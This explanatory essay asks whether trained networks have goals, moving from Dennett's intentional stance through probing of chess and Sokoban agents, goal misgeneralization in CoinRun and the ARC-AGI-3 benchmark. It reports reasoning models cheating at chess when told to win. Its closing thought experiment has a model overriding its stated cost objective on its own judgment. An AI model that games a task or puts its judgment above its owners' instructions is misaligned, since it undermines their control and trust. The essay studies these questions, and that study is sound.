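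Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and goals, in the only sense he thought worth defending, if people can predict it reliably and in detail this way. The program doesn't need a line of code for each belief or goal. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he mentions a programmer who complained that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful and accurate, although nothing in the program stated that rule. McDermott's test would miss a goal like this because there would be no routine to rename.

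Searle would say that attributing goals to the chess computer is a convenient way of talking, like saying that an automatic door knows when to open. Dennett denied that there was a more genuine kind of goal to contrast them with. Neither can refute the other by pointing to the computer's behaviour, because they agree about how it behaves.

Dennett also had an answer to relabelling. In *True Believers* (1981), he pointed out that a thermostat's mechanism could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about the mechanism makes its single "belief" about heat. As a system gains more senses and more ways of acting, fewer alternative readings fit everything it does. A grid of 15 cells could describe a lobby, a warehouse or a page of a puzzle book, but it would be much harder to find a second subject that fitted every sentence in a language model's training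 data.

Ned Block raised a serious difficulty for this view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He described a machine that gives sensible answers by looking each one up in an enormous table. Chess endgame tablebases come close to this. An opponent can predict a tablebase perfectly by assuming that it wants to win, yet it contains only positions and results. Shannon showed that a complete table for chess would be far too large to build, so any real program that plays whole games well must use a more compact method. Dennett expected that when the intentional stance worked on such a program, researchers could interpret some of its internal states as representations. Researchers have since looked for such states in game-playing networks.

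### Concepts and plans inside game networks

AlphaZero learned without human games, and its training objective didn't include king safety or mobility. McGrath and colleagues, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), nevertheless recovered many human chess concepts from its network. They used *probing*, in which a researcher records the network's internal activity for many positions, calculates a concept such as king safety for each position with an ordinary chess program, and fits a simple formula that predicts the concept from the activity. If the formula works on new positions, the activity contains information about that concept.

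Many of these concepts became predictable at about the point in training when the network's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this was a critical period for acquiring chess knowledge. The result is evidence that a network trained only on wins and losses can contain concepts a chess player would recognise.

One weakness of probing is that it can detect information the network doesn't use. A network that receives every piece's position has the information needed to compute many concepts, and a probe may do part of that computation itself.

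In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that human games don't contain and chose positions that illustrated them. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions and then did better on new positions of the same kind. The concepts were therefore regular enough for people to learn from examples, though four players are too few to show how well most people would learn them.

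The grandmasters also had different aims from AlphaZero. It learned to evaluate positions assuming best play, while a person may choose a move because a tired opponent will find it hard to answer. A concept that serves AlphaZero's objective can seem pointless to someone with a different objective.

To show that a network uses what it represents, researchers have to change its internal activity. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues did this with one of Leela's networks, switching off its search so that it had to choose a move in a single pass. They took difficult tactical positions, made a small change that altered the best move, and copied the network's activity on one square from the altered position into the original. Replacing the activity on the square where the network should move on its following turn had an unusually large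 effect on the move it chose now. A probe could also predict that later move 92% of the time in positions where the network rated one line as clearly best.

Thomas Bush and colleagues found something similar in 2025 in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The designers hadn't given the agent a planner, but the researchers could use probes to read from its network where it would walk and which way it would push each box. When they wrote a different route into the network's activity, the agent often followed it.

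These networks represent their situations in detail, and at least some also represent what they are about to do, which undermines any general claim that trained networks merely react. But a plan for pushing a box onto a target doesn't include a reason why anyone would want the box there.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A network can plan competently and still aim at something other than its reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was correct. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When tested on levels with the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored the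 coin and ran to the end.

The agent still picks up many coins by accident because they lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later version of the experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the trained agent missed a coin, it kept moving right.

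Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended objective. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, the agent earns little reward for this.

The reward during training couldn't distinguish "reach the coin" from "go right", because both led to the same behaviour. The same ambiguity limits inverse reinforcement learning. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels reduced the ambiguity and greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could also find them anywhere else in it.

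It is harder to say what goal the original agent was pursuing. The learning method trains two parts together: an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates the return from each situation. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were highest near the end of a level, and the coin made no clear difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic seemed to favour the wall and the actor seemed to favour moving right, while neither responded much to the coin.

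Agents in other games learned different substitutes for the intended goal. One agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, and sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

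### Measuring whether behaviour has a goal

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a numerical test that resembles Dennett's intentional stance, though they don't present it that way. The test calculates which of two explanations makes an agent's observed path more probable. The *agent* explanation is that the path comes from pursuing one of a list of possible goals, and the *device* explanation is that it comes from a fixed rule with no goal.

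They tried it in a small grid where any accessible cell could be the goal. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation:

| Behaviour | Agent | Device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
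| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

When the policy went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, its path was about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Pursuing the wrong goal therefore looks as purposeful as pursuing the right one. The policy that had memorised its moves got stuck, and the test correctly classified it as a device.

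The test makes Dennett's idea falsifiable, and therefore more useful. But it requires a list of possible goals in advance, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical outside small grids. It can also identify only the kinds of goals on its list, which includes "go to this cell" but not "keep the parcel dry because someone needs it".

### Games without instructions

Unlike all these agents, a current language model can explain why a robot should drive round a patient, citing injury, pain and the purpose of hospitals. Its training text includes many people's descriptions of what matters to them, and changing "crate" to "patient" in its instructions changes its input. By the modest definition above, such models very probably represent what outcomes matter to people.

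Searle would say the model is still only arranging symbols. Harnad's dictionary analogy fits better, since a model trained only on text learns words from other words, though many models now also learn from images. Dennett would ask whether assuming the model knows about injury helps predict what it does. The philosophers still disagree, but no longer about whether anything inside the system changes when a patient replaces a crate.

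A model that explains chess fluently may have read about it thousands of times, so its explanation doesn't show that it can work out the point of a game for itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to remove that advantage. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and offers at most five keys, an undo button and a click. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but doesn't give the rules or explain what counts as winning.

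The designers also removed familiar meanings. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects such as flowers or keys, and green doesn't mean "go". The foundation keeps the games' informal names secret because they might give away the goal. The player can rely only on basic concepts such as objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose, and has to work out the objective from how the game behaves.

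It scores each completed level by comparing the model's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. Later levels count for more. A model with a low total may therefore have solved levels slowly, and a total of 60% doesn't mean it won 60% of the games. The foundation tested every game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed it on their first attempt.

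Scores rose very quickly during 2026. These figures come from the foundation and from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which describes a *harness*, or software that gives the model tools and a memory.

| Date | Model and harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, none | 55 semi-private | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, none | 25 public | 13.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, NVIDIA's | 25 public | 85.1% |
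| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard | semi-private | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | semi-private | 99.9% |

The public games are easier, and harness designers can study them in advance, so the 85.1% score on them isn't comparable with scores on the semi-private games.

The two September results come from the same model on the same day. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that similar settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Much of the difficulty was evidently in remembering what the model had already worked out, as an agent can identify a goal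 on one turn and forget it on the next.

With its notes or reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. A system probably could not finish new games this efficiently without working out what ends a level, so the result is strong evidence that a current language model can represent an objective nobody has described to it.

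Failures on this benchmark are harder to interpret than successes. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that the model could perceive the grids well enough and the harness had supplied a strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that performance depends on perception rather than planning. A model that can't pick out the objects in a grid can't infer what to do with them, so a score of 0% may not measure its ability to infer goals.

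Astra could also test different ideas about the goal while it was still learning. Suppose the first level of a new game ends when the player's piece reaches a bright square at the right-hand edge. The goal could be to reach the square or to reach the edge. If the square is in the middle of the second level, a player that is still learning can try both and keep the one that works. The CoinRun agent could not do this because it had finished learning before anyone moved the coin.

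The designers removed from the games everything that could matter to anyone, and a model wins by reaching an arbitrary arrangement of coloured cells. The games therefore don't test whether a model understands why an outcome matters to people.

### Acting on a purpose

A model that understands what people want from a game may still do something else. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some reasoning models cheated when told to win at chess against a much stronger program. These models could have explained that a game won by cheating isn't a win in the usual sense.

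Representing the harm that a cost is meant to prevent is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to avoid it. Suppose an engineer adds a state variable that records whether the lobby floor is wet, so the robot can track the water perfectly and predict which of its routes will spread it. If the cost of a wet floor is 0, the robot still drives through the puddle. A robot without the variable keeps the floor dry if driving through the puddle adds a cost of 3.

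People can also understand what matters to someone without caring about it. A con artist may understand a victim's hopes very well and use that understanding against them. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume argue that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Others reply that someone who fully grasped another person's suffering would already have some motive to relieve it. Whichever view is right about people, nothing in a planner's design creates such a motive. A state variable influences the best plan only if it affects a cost or what the robot can do.

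Language models are less clear-cut, because the same network that explains a purpose also chooses the actions, and its developers have usually trained it to follow instructions. A clear statement of the purpose changed what Çağatan and Zhao's model did with its boat, but its hidden score still fell well short of the maximum. The model may have lacked the skill to do better, or the purpose may have influenced only some of its choices.

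Knowing the purpose of a penalty is most useful when the designer's numbers no longer fit the situation. For example, the robot with the waterproof lid could go straight through the puddle if it knew that the penalty was there to protect the parcel and acted on that knowledge.

Experimenters could test this directly with the crate and the patient. They could have a language model steer the robot, instruct it to minimise total cost, and give cell P a surcharge of 1 in both buildings. If the model crushes the crate but drives round the patient, it has let its knowledge of what a patient is override the stated objective. Most people would be relieved, but the same disposition could lead a model to override a correct cost because it had misunderstood what its owner wanted, and they might feel differently about that.
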